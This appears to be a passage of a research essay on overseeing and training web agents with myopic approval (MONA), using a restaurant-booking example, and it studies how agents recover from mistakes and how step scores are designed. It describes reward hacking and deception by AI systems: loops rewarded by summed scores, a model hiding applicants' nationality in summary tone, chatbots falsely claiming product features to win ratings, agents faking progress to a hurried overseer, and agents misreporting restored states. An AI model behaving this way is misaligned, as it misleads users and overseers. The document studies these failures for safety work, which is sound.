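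An agent that doesn't always pick its favourite step can escape by chance. If it clicks "Book" on one visit in ten, it leaves the home page after ten visits on average, having wasted 18 clicks. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) makes the general point that random choices can partly replace memory. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), in which a language model had to open a mechanical puzzle box, hints at a similar effect. The model fell into fewer loops when its observations were noisier, and it succeeded more often in the conditions with fewer loops. That is only a correlation, but random disturbances may have helped the model escape its loops.

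Continued myopic optimisation on the same approvals makes the agent less likely to leave the loop by clicking "Book", because the overseer scores "Menu" higher on every visit. Once the agent clicks "Book" on only one visit in a hundred, it wastes 198 clicks in the loop on average.

### Who has to remember the first visit

Shah relied on an overseer who sees the history of the attempt and so approves of "Book" on the second visit to the home page. This reliably ends the loop only if the agent sees the history too.

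If the agent can tell the second visit from the first but the overseer can't, the agent has no reason to act differently, because the overseer still scores "Menu" higher on both visits.

If only the overseer sees the history, the agent learns from an average of conflicting scores. Suppose it clicks "Menu" with probability $p$ and always goes back afterwards. It then visits the home page $1/(1-p)$ times per attempt on average, so first visits make up a share $1-p$ of the total. "Menu" scores one point more than "Book" on first visits and one point less on later ones, which gives it an average advantage of

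$$(1-p)-p=1-2p$$

Training makes "Menu" more likely when $p$ is below one half and less likely when it is above. The agent therefore settles on clicking each link half the time. It still books the table, but makes one needless trip to the menu per booking on average.

If the agent and the overseer both see the history, the agent can learn to open the menu once, go back and then click "Book". Each wrong link adds two clicks, so an agent that meets five such pages on a 50-step route would finish in 60 steps. If the overseer overrates several links on the same page, the agent may have to try each of them, but it will eventually run out of overrated links.

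The history doesn't help if the overseer reads it as a reason to continue. An overseer who believes in studying the menu first may conclude from the record of the first visit that the customer hasn't seen the desserts yet, and may keep approving another look until they consider the time limit.

### When the agent ignores its record or follows it too closely

Language-model agents usually keep a record of their earlier steps, which helps them avoid repetition. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 records from Qwen3-8B's attempts at tasks that require many calls to software tools. They removed the most recent call and its result from a copy of each record, then sampled the model's next step from both versions. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record contained it and in 48.8% when it didn't.

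Over a whole attempt, having a record of earlier steps doesn't reliably stop an agent from repeating them. With its full history, the same model repeated an earlier call and got the same result in 29% of attempts. This figure rose to 57.3% when the model had to summarise its history to save space. In about a quarter of attempts with summaries, it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Listing the steps already tried in the summary hardly helped. An overseer who reads the full history may therefore be scoring an agent that has only a summary, or one that doesn't use the information it has.

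A record of mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models' next updates were, even though the researchers judged each update on its own. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

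Reasoning doesn't always provide this protection. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models tried to solve problems with an earlier failed attempt in their context, along with a signal that it was wrong. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, fell from 66% to 25% on one set of competition maths problems. The decline was smaller for most other combinations of model and test, and accuracy improved in a few.

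These findings undermine another assumption of the recovery model, that $f$ stays the same however many mistakes the agent has made. If each mistake in the record makes the next one more likely, an agent's $f$ could start well below one half and rise above it after a few mistakes. Deleting the record would prevent this, but the agent would then go back to looping between the home page and the menu.

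### Undo functions

If designers let the agent return to an earlier state in a single step, it can recover from several wrong turns as easily as from one. A reader commenting on Farquhar and colleagues' post suggested that the overseer could watch the result of a step, say "oops" and roll it back. But if the overseer does this throughout training, the agent gets no practice in leaving the menu page and will need the same rollback when it works alone.

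The simplest way for a web agent to undo a step is to reopen an earlier address. In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) let a language model decide after each step whether to go back and to which address. An agent based on Llama 3.3 completed 44.3% of one set of tasks on live websites with this function, and 38.1% with only an ordinary back button. The function made little difference when the agent was limited to eight steps, but more when it had enough steps to benefit from a second try.

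Reopening a web address doesn't always restore the page. A half-completed booking form may come back empty, and the list of free tables may have changed. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) therefore has its agent retrace its steps in a separate browser tab and compare each page with a stored copy before switching over. About 40% of the tasks the agent completed involved at least one return to an earlier page, and fewer than 3% involved five or more. Some of these returns were jumps to a more promising option, so not all of them followed a mistake.

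Dihan and colleagues tried a search with basic backtracking, which lowered the success rate on 155 tasks from 54.8% to 51.6%, a difference of five tasks. Their complete system, which backtracked more carefully and had better rules for choosing the next step, reached 60%, so the careful backtracking explains only part of the improvement.

An agent's chance of finishing also depends on where it returns to. In the model without recovery, an agent restored to the halfway point of a 50-step task finishes 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% if it starts again. Bang and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed. The agent succeeded more often when they restored an exact state from partway through the attempt than when it restarted from the beginning, especially if it had only a few tries.

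The results were much weaker when the models had to restore the earlier state themselves. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 38.8% to 41.6%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, and neither change was larger than the variation between runs. Some agents carried on as if they had restored the state when they hadn't. An unreliable undo function adds errors off the route, where the recovery model is most sensitive to them.

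Even a perfect undo function can create a loop. If it restores both the home page and the agent's record from before the click on "Menu", the agent is back in the situation in which it made the mistake, and a policy that still prefers "Menu" will click it again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk and proposes a separate memory that survives the rollback. This memory would keep the discovery that the menu page has no booking form, but not the claim that the agent is on that page. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.6 percentage points over other approaches.

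*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for engineering tasks. It restores the agent's files and its record together, then adds a summary of the failed attempt. On 82 tasks, agents with this system did better than both agents that continued from where they were stuck and agents that restarted with notes from earlier attempts. The system can restore files in the agent's workspace, but it can't undo the effects of a request sent to an outside service.

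### Step limits

Most agents also have a step limit, which caps how long a loop can run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that widely used software for building agents includes such limits, and that the makers of one package warn of infinite loops if developers switch the limits off.

An agent that recovers from wrong steps needs a step limit high enough to allow for the extra steps. With both error rates at 10% and no dead ends, the agent in the model completes a 50-step task 0.5% of the time within 50 steps, 44% within 60 and 91% within 70. A higher limit doesn't help an agent that is stuck going back and forth between the home page and the menu.

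Designers can also block repeated steps, but this doesn't give the agent a better one. When Chen and colleagues refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, Qwen3-8B still attempted a repeat in 71% of tasks. They had more success when they paired each repeated call with the first non-repeating step the agent took later in the same attempt, and trained the model to prefer the later step.

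This reduced the share of attempts with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average length from 15 steps to fewer than five, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. In a 32-billion-parameter model, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Breaking a loop therefore reliably saves steps, but the agent still has to choose the right next action.

### Purchases, messages and other dead ends

An undo function can't help an agent that has already reached a dead end. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for fully reversing an action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. If the agent cancels a restaurant reservation for a fully booked night, it may know every detail of the booking, but only the restaurant can reinstate it, and another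 customer may already have the table.

Many actions are harder to undo than a click on "Menu" but aren't dead ends. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of an email that the agent can correct with a second email and a ticket that it can cancel for a fee. *Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly distinguishes between actions an agent can compensate for and those it can't reverse at all, such as completed payments. In the recovery model, a mistake that needs compensation takes more than one step to undo. Booking the wrong ticket becomes a dead end if the cancellation fee uses up the money the customer set aside for the replacement.

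An agent can sometimes still complete a task after an irreversible action. For example, an agent that sends the customer's phone number to the wrong restaurant can't take the message back, but it can still book the right table. This attempt would count as a complete recovery in the success rate, but the customer might not consider it one, because the wrong restaurant still has their number.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions for editing files or sending messages. They put 21.5% of all the tools, and 57% of the tools that change anything, in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI system, he agreed with 75 and rated most of the others as harder to reverse. The percentages also can't be used as the value of $h$, because they count tools rather than mistakes, and an agent may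 use some tools far more often than others, such as reading a hundred pages for every message it sends.

Undoing an action can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that someone else had made since the copy was saved. An agent that restored yesterday's copy of a restaurant's reservation list would delete every booking made since then.

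It is therefore better to catch these mistakes before they happen. In the 50-step model with both error rates at 10% and $h$ at 5%, a check that turned four in five dead ends into ordinary mistakes would raise the success rate from 73% to 94%. But it is hard to know which steps to check. Dihan and colleagues' agent flagged buttons that might change something permanently, then watched what the browser sent after the click. Only about 37% of the flagged clicks made such a change.

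The agent can't avoid these steps either, because confirming the reservation is one of them. It could ask the customer first, but this would mean frequent interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, and a simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have required permission about 1.6 times per run. The answers also have to be better than the judgements used to train the agent. If the person who answers shares the overseer's mistaken belief about which date the customer wanted, they will approve the wrong booking too.

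## How to score a step that undoes a mistake

When an agent has opened the menu by mistake, going back is the right click, but a perfect customer would never have needed it, so it isn't obvious how to score it. The score the overseer chooses determines whether the agent learns to recover. If training adds up the scores, that choice can also determine whether the agent learns to make mistakes on purpose.

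### Three rules for the same click

An overseer can compare a click with the route they would have taken from the start, with the best step available now, or with the progress it makes. To measure progress, let $d(s)$ again be the smallest number of steps that would complete the task from state $s$, and let a step's score be the amount by which it lowers $d$. Suppose an agent opens the menu and then either scrolls down to the desserts or goes back:

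| Rule | Opening the menu | Scrolling | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best step now | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Progress | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An overseer who sticks to the original route considers the attempt spoiled and rejects every step after the click on "Menu". Going back then scores no higher than scrolling, so training doesn't change what the agent does on the menu page. The agent may follow the direct route perfectly and still be unable to recover from one wrong click.

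Under the other two rules, going back scores highest, so a myopic agent learns to leave the menu. Progress scores also distinguish a harmless wrong step, such as scrolling, which scores 0, from a worse one, such as clicking from the menu to the wine list, which scores −1. In a dead end, $d$ is infinite, so the overseer needs a measure that stays finite, such as the chance of still finishing in time.

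MONA's approval is a forecast $V(s')$ of how well the task will go from the next state. The corresponding progress score is $V(s')-V(s)$. $V(s)$ is the same for every link on a page, so subtracting it doesn't change which link scores highest. A myopic agent therefore learns the same behaviour from either score.

The two scores have very different effects if training adds them up. Suppose every page from which the agent can still book gets a forecast near 1. An agent that wanders for 50 clicks would collect nearly 50 points, while one that books in three clicks would collect about 3. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts and late finishes.

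### When it pays to go wrong first

Summed scores can also reward an agent for repeating a mistake. Suppose clicking "Menu" scores −0.2, going back scores +1, and booking takes one click and scores 1. An agent that books at once scores 1. Each loop of opening the menu and going back adds 0.8, so in 50 steps an agent can complete 24 loops and then book, for a total of 20.2.

A myopic agent has no incentive to make a mistake just to undo it. On the home page it books, because booking scores 1 and opening the menu scores −0.2. With a horizon of two steps it still books, because opening the menu and going back earns only 0.8. With a horizon of three it can open the menu, go back and then book for a total of 1.8, so it learns to open the menu first. Developers who lengthen the horizon to make up for poor forecasts therefore need to check that the scores don't reward such loops.

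One remedy is to penalise "Menu" by at least as much as going back earns. Progress scores do this automatically. If $\Phi(s)$ is any measure of how close state $s$ is to completion, the changes in $\Phi$ over an attempt add up to

$$\sum_{t}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

because the terms in between cancel, as in the performance difference lemma. A loop ends where it started, so it earns exactly zero, however often the agent repeats it.

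With a discount $\gamma$ on later scores, the plain difference no longer cancels. At $\gamma=0.9$, an agent on the menu page that gains 1 by going back and then loses 1 by reopening the menu comes out 0.1 ahead. *Potential-based shaping* corrects for this by adding

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the task's own reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policies unchanged. *TACO* (2026) restates the argument: if $\Phi$ is zero in every final state, the discounted additions sum to $-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$, which the agent can't influence.

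The theorem holds even if $\Phi$ is wrong, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, and even if $\Phi$ changes during training. But this protects against overseer mistakes only if the agent also pursues the task's real reward over the whole attempt. Suppose the overseer gives the home page a potential of 0.4, the booking form 0.5 and the menu 0.6. A far-sighted agent that also gets a reward of 1 for a completed booking will still book in the end, since it has to give back whatever it gained by opening the menu. A myopic agent clicks "Menu" because that raises the potential most. It then stays there, since going back lowers the potential by 0.2 and scrolling doesn't change it.

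Some developers deliberately give up the theorem's guarantee. *Tev* (2026) rewards agents on long tasks by the change in a progress measure that reaches 1 only when the task's automatic check passes. Since the final potential isn't zero, an attempt that gets halfway earns more than one that makes no progress, although any successful attempt still earns more than any failed one. This lets the agent learn from tasks it can't yet finish. The agent also loses as much reward for losing progress as it gains for regaining it.

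### What people reward in practice

When an agent loops back to where it started, the scores human trainers give along the way tend not to add up to zero. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called these loops "positive circuits" and traced them to people's tendency to give more reward than punishment. They studied the problem at greater length in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). In earlier experiments with Tetris and a simulated car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris programs could barely clear a line.

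In the new experiment, volunteers pressed one key to reward a simulated robot and another to punish it as it looked for water in a maze of 30 squares. A program called TAMER learned to predict each person's feedback, and the robot chose its moves to maximise those predictions. Knox and Stone varied the discount factor from 0, which counts only the immediate reward (myopic optimisation), to 1, which counts all later rewards in full. The more weight the robot gave to later rewards, the less often it reached the water. After training, 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained at least one loop of moves with a positive total reward. Half of the people who punished more than they rewarded still produced a model with such a loop.

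Another test used reward models from 19 people who had taught the simulated car to climb a hill. When the agent counted all future reward in full, it performed as badly as possible with all 19 models. It also collected more predicted human reward than a myopic agent that climbed the hill.

These results favour myopic training, but in a variation of the maze experiment, robots with a discount of 0.99 recovered better than myopic ones. Knox and Stone made the robot return to the start after it found the water and let it count rewards from later rounds, so finishing no longer ended its rewards. The 0.99 robots then succeeded about as often as the myopic ones. When Knox and Stone placed the 19 successfully trained 0.99 robots on each of ten squares off the shortest route, 18 reached the water from all ten. When they blocked the route, nine found a way around, while no robot with a discount below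 0.9 did.

A far-sighted agent that knows where the reward is can work out a way back, while a myopic one depends on scores for the squares it strays into, or similar ones. However, the robots had a perfect map and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move. In a later experiment, a version that concentrated its calculations on nearby squares took an average of 272 moves to first reach the water, compared with 93. Robots trained with different discounts may also have had different amounts of practice off the route.

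*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) argues that people create these loops because they use a reward to tell the learner that a step was right, and don't expect the learner to collect as many rewards as possible. In its experiment, 39 people scored single moves by virtual dogs that were supposed to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. Scores ran from −1, a mild shock, to +1, a few treats. For 36 of the 39, the scores contained a loop with a positive total. On average, a dog that walked along the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start received a net score of 1.20.

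Sixteen participants rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. With myopic optimisation, the dog has no incentive to plan a loop, but this kind of feedback still gives it no reason to prefer walking towards the house over walking away from it. A web overseer who approves every click that looks permissible would also produce an aimless agent.

People also failed to fix the loops when a learner exploited them. In a further experiment, 180 participants trained dogs that either maximised reward or treated each score as a hint about the right move. Participants taught the full task to the dogs that took hints. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting rewards there without entering the house. Participants didn't reduce the rewards for the intermediate steps, although doing so would have ended the loops.

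### Scores that change as the agent improves

People can also score the same step differently depending on how well the agent behaved before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed people a virtual dog that behaved badly, tolerably or well for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same tolerable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if tolerably and −10.8 if well.

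MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the *advantage*

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

which measures how much better step $a$ is than what the current policy $\pi$ would do on average. When a click has a certain result and no immediate reward, the advantage is just $V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi}(s)$, a progress score based on the agent's own prospects. If people gave exactly this feedback, loops would earn nothing as long as the policy stayed the same.

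Ho and colleagues' participants came somewhat closer to this. When they trained a single dog that improved over time, the loop through the garden still earned 0.67 after two perfect days. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it earned 0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But participants still rewarded correct intermediate steps.

Scores that depend on how well the agent usually does cause trouble when developers store them. Early in training, an overseer may praise an agent for going back after only two pages of the menu, because the agent usually reads them all. Months later, the same overseer may give no score for a routine click on "Book". An approval model trained on both judgements may learn that a short detour is better than the direct route. MacGlashan and colleagues note that TAMER, which assumes that scores don't depend on the current policy, could unlearn a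 behaviour as the trainer's praise faded. Their own algorithm, COACH, uses each score to adjust the current policy directly. For a stored dataset, asking overseers to rank several links on the same page would probably be safer, since a ranking doesn't depend on how well the agent usually does.

### Labels that stop at the first error

The same scoring question arises for language models that solve maths problems step by step. A *process reward model* scores each step of a written solution, and developers train it on labelled steps. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual labels for a failed solution end at the first wrong step. Stopping there saves work, and it made sense for older models, which rarely corrected their mistakes, so the steps after an error were probably wrong too. But a process reward model trained on these labels has no examples of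 corrections to learn from. In the booking task, the labels would end at the click on "Menu".

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues tested three existing scoring models on solutions with correct final answers. Some of the solutions were correct throughout, while others contained a mistake that the solver later fixed. The models should have accepted all of them:

| Scoring model | Accepted when error-free | Accepted after a corrected mistake |
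|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues then had a language model label every step according to two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. This is the best-step rule applied to reasoning. People who checked the labels from one such model, o1, found 96% of them sound.

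The resulting scoring model judged individual steps better than the others. Its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the next best. But o1 also helped label the test set, so some of that lead may reflect agreement with o1's labelling tendencies. When picking the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, the model chose a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best.

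Labelling past the first error gave only a small gain in a more controlled comparison. With the same set of solutions, accuracy in picking the best of 64 was 79.2% with full labels and 78.0% with labels that ended at the first error. When Yang and colleagues added solutions so that both versions had the same number of labelled steps, the difference disappeared. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, full labels still led by two problems. None of these tests trained a solver on the scores, so they don't show whether a solver would learn to correct itself more often.

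An automatic alternative is to have a model continue several times from a given step and label the step right if any continuation reaches the correct answer. Yang and colleagues point out that this approves a wrong step whenever the model recovers from it. Clicking "Menu" would be labeled right because the agent can still book the table. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, and two models agreed on only 79% of the steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses the first problem by having a judge read what follows and label a step wrong if later reasoning had to repair it. An overseer who used this rule and error cessation would reject "Menu" and approve going back.

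ProcessBench, a popular benchmark, gives developers little reason to make this change. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes it as a test in which a scoring model must find the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. A model can therefore get a perfect result without judging any step that corrects a mistake.

### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

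Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that adding up a process reward model's scores could quickly ruin the model being trained. They trained a scoring model on 800,000 human step labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the maths model's average score on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Giving it the correct answers to a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

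The scoring model gave high scores to steps that sketched a plan and low scores to wrong calculations, often with good reason. But when the scores were summed, planning steps raised the total and attempts at a solution lowered it, so the trained model learned to plan without solving anything. This is close to what Kokotajlo feared, since every step looks good to the judge and nothing gets done. A horizon of one might not have prevented it, because another sentence of planning may still score higher than a risky calculation.

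Cheng and colleagues' remedy, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score, so more planning can't make up for a bad calculation. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero. Training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the model averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when it learned only from whether its final answers were right. At update 270, reward hacking returned in another form, with outputs such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. Also using correct answers to a tenth of the problems avoided this and raised the average to 53.3%.

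Taking the minimum also prevents the agent from gaining reward by looping, but it gives almost no credit for recovery. If "Menu" scores −0.2, the attempt is worth −0.2 whether the agent then goes back (+1) and clicks "Book" (+1) or scrolls through the menu at −0.1 per step. The later steps earn nothing in either case. Training therefore discourages opening the menu but doesn't teach the agent to leave it, unless scrolling scores below −0.2. Cheng and colleagues use a smoothed version of the minimum, but with their settings, going back would keep only about six millionths of its score.

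*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sketches a way around this for reasoning models, which is to remove retracted steps and then judge only the reasoning that remains. Judging a solution by its worst step assumes that an error spoils everything after it, but that isn't true if the solver can retract the error. In the booking task, going back would remove the −0.2 and raise the attempt's value to 1, the same as booking at once. A hundred loops would earn no more than that, though the agent would need a time limit or a small penalty per click to discourage them. A step that cancelled a reservation would still be judged, because going back a page doesn't restore the reservation.

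Other recent work teaches corrections without scoring the whole attempt. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) turns a model's searches, including failed branches, into training examples and grades each backtrack separately from whether the problem was solved. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from a solution that has just gone wrong and trains the model to prefer a step that fixes the error over one that continues from it. For the booking agent, this method would compare going back with scrolling once the menu is already open. The mistaken click on "Menu" comes before that choice, so the training rewards the correction without rewarding the mistake.

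## What the overseer sees and how large a step is

To reject a click on "Menu", an overseer has to recognise that it doesn't help with the booking. How easy that is depends partly on whether they see only the link, the page it opens, or the finished attempt. It also depends on whether they judge one click at a time or as many as a hundred together. Developers decide both when they set up the training.

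### Judging a click before or after it runs

An overseer who judges a click in advance has to predict which page it will open and how useful that page will be. Once the page has loaded, the overseer only has to judge how useful it is. Shah therefore recommended that overseers of computer-use agents see the immediate result of each step. He considered this safe and expected it to prevent simple mistakes such as approving "Menu".

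Seeing the next page corrects an overseer who misread the link or forgot where it leads. It doesn't correct one who believes a sensible customer reads the menu first, because the click did exactly what that overseer wanted. If the booking page fails to load one time in twenty, seeing the next page will also sometimes make a click on "Book" look like a mistake, but these errors are independent and average out.

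*VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) trained a model to judge steps by comparing screenshots from before and after each action. On phone and web tasks, the model reached an F1 score of 0.846, compared with 0.662 for a similar model that used written descriptions of the expected change. The gap was widest for changes that are hard to describe, such as an icon switching state. Qian also used the model to tell an agent when a step had failed. With this check after each action, the agent completed 24.8% of 34 phone tasks, compared with 21.4% without it, a difference of only about one task per run.

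Qian's model learned partly from successful attempts and treated every step in them as correct, so if an attempt included a detour to the menu, the click on "Menu" counted as correct. A model trained this way is better at checking whether a click worked than whether it was worth making.

The next screen often doesn't give the overseer enough information to answer the second question. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* that the purpose of an action may become clear only after later actions. Bu and colleagues had annotators review 300 failed attempts at desktop tasks and mark the first step at which the original mistake became recognisable. Many mistakes became recognisable only several steps after they were made. An overseer who sees only the next screen will therefore catch misdirected clicks more reliably than bad plans.

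*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues for judging actions before they are taken, because many actions on real systems are irreversible and criticism after the fact is therefore impractical. Developers can avoid this problem during training by running the agent on a copy of the website, where cancelling a reservation has no real consequences. But the finished agent works on the real site, so any check on a cancellation has to happen before the agent acts. An approval model that has learned to rely on seeing the page that follows an action would be of little use for that check.

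Farquhar and colleagues' proof still rules out any incentive to influence later states when the overseer sees the next page. Showing that page may seem to break MONA's rule that approval must not depend on the observed consequences of a step, but in the proof's causal diagram, the step affects the resulting state, and that state affects the approval. The agent still has a reason to make the next page look good, for instance by typing "Table reserved for 8 pm" into a search box where a hurried overseer will see it.

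### Six ways to build approval

An overseer can also look much further ahead than one page. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of the score | What happens after a click on "Book" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's own plan | The overseer predicts how they would finish the task from there | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
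| Overseer's forecast | The overseer predicts how useful the click is if the agent continues | Depends on the overseer understanding the plan |
| Stronger predictor | A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | May predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Overseer's simulated result | The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
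| Agent's simulated result | The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Prevents only hacks that rely on something the simulator lacks |
| Full outcome | The agent finishes the real task, and the score copies ordinary reinforcement learning | Gives no protection against multi-step hacks |

Their main experiments used the overseer's forecast, and they left others to find the best balance in a realistic setting. Heath began this work with learned approval in Camera Dropbox but has not yet tested scores from simulated results.

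Developers already use simulated results in other kinds of training, for example to label the steps of maths solutions automatically. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) mentions similar methods for agents. An agent trained on scores from simulated results gets little of MONA's protection, even if each step is reinforced only by its own score.

The constructions lower in the table protect less well against hacking but are better at exposing the overseer's mistakes. For example, an overseer who has to finish the booking from the menu page will notice that they must first go back, whereas one who only makes forecasts can overrate "Menu" indefinitely.

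### How simulated outcomes brought a hack back

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval from simulated outcomes in their loan experiment, where a model normally decides on applications from its own summaries. For this test, a model frozen during training read each summary and made the decision instead. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. They still trained with myopic optimisation.

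As under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. Changing only the nationality in an application affected the decision. Because the approval counted the second step's reward in the first step's score, the model had an incentive to help the frozen model, though not its own later self.

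This hack earned unusually high reward because nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. A booking task offers less to exploit if the agent can earn the reward only by making a real reservation for the right time. Letting a frozen agent finish that task would mostly show that opening the menu wastes clicks. The danger of simulated outcomes therefore depends on how closely the outcome reward matches what the developers want.

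### The case for hindsight

Predictions have their own weakness, because the agent can influence them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in chatbots that give advice. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate advice before they know how it turned out, the chatbot can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* instead simulates what happens after the advice and shows the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. The simulator needn't be accurate in every detail, because the chatbot's exaggerated claims don't change the facts the simulator uses.

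In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product or none, and compared pairs of conversations. With immediate feedback, it compared them right after the choice. With hindsight feedback, it was first told how the purchase had turned out, such as whether a television really had the resolution the customer needed. Each chatbot learned from 10,000 comparisons.

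Training a chatbot on immediate feedback raised its ratings but led to worse purchases. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

Two hundred people then used the two shopping chatbots. True utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The regret rate was how often people chose to return what they had bought.

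| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so their immediate ratings would not have revealed which one was misleading them. An overseer who approves a web agent's steps after reading its explanations could be misled in the same way.

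Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent this. They classify telling people what they want to hear as a single-step reward hack, and propose to address it with better oversight. They also accept that MONA may reduce performance. They object to hindsight because it can reward multi-step hacks, as in the loan experiment, and they consider foresight safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes, which a web agent's tasks often are. Their test also gave the chatbot little opportunity for a multi-step hack, because the outcome followed from a single purchase.

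Developers of a booking agent could use outcomes to check the overseers' judgment without turning outcomes directly into scores. If attempts that open the menu keep taking longer, the developers could show the overseers this pattern and ask them to judge the link again. This might correct a mistaken belief that the overseers share, which averaging their scores would not remove. But approval would then depend partly on outcomes, so if agents can fake a successful booking, the overseers may gradually learn to approve the steps that lead to the fake.

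### One hundred clicks or one block

Shah also suggested changing the size of a step. If a single action is just a button click, he would have the agent take perhaps 100 of them before the overseer gives a score. An overseer with five minutes for 100 clicks can spend three seconds on each or the full five minutes judging all 100 together. Spending only three seconds on each click makes the lapses of attention in Shah's restaurant example more likely.

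Progress is also easier to see over a block of clicks than over a single click. Suppose a competent block of 100 clicks raises the chance of finishing a long task by 0.5 more than an aimless block does, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The competent block then gets the higher score 88% of the time. If every click contributes equally, a useful click raises the chance by only 0.005 more than a useless one, and with the same error it gets the higher score just 50.5% of the time.

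Enough judgements would average these errors out, but judging clicks separately takes about 100 times as many as judging blocks of 100 clicks, because each block score gives information about all 100. The advantage of judging blocks shrinks if they are harder to judge. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of the error, so the advantage disappears when the errors on blocks are ten times as large as those on clicks.

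Blocks also make recovery easier to score. If the agent opens the menu, goes back and carries on, the overseer sees only that the block ended closer to a booking and doesn't have to score each click. But the two wasted clicks get the same score as the others, so training discourages them only because blocks without a detour tend to get slightly further. We expect this to produce an agent that finishes its tasks but is slow to lose its inefficient habits.

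The main danger is reward hacking inside the block. MONA offers no protection against a hack that fits within the block, just as it offers none against a hack that fits within a longer optimisation horizon. A larger block also gives the overseer more behaviour to misjudge. A page with 21 links offers 21 possible clicks, but three such pages in a row offer 9,261 possible sequences of clicks, and the agent needs to find only one that the overseer overrates.

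A large block also delays the overseer's judgement. If a mistake is equally likely anywhere in a block of 100 clicks, the agent makes about 50 more clicks on average before the overseer scores the block. By then the agent may have filled in a form for the wrong restaurant or cancelled a reservation.

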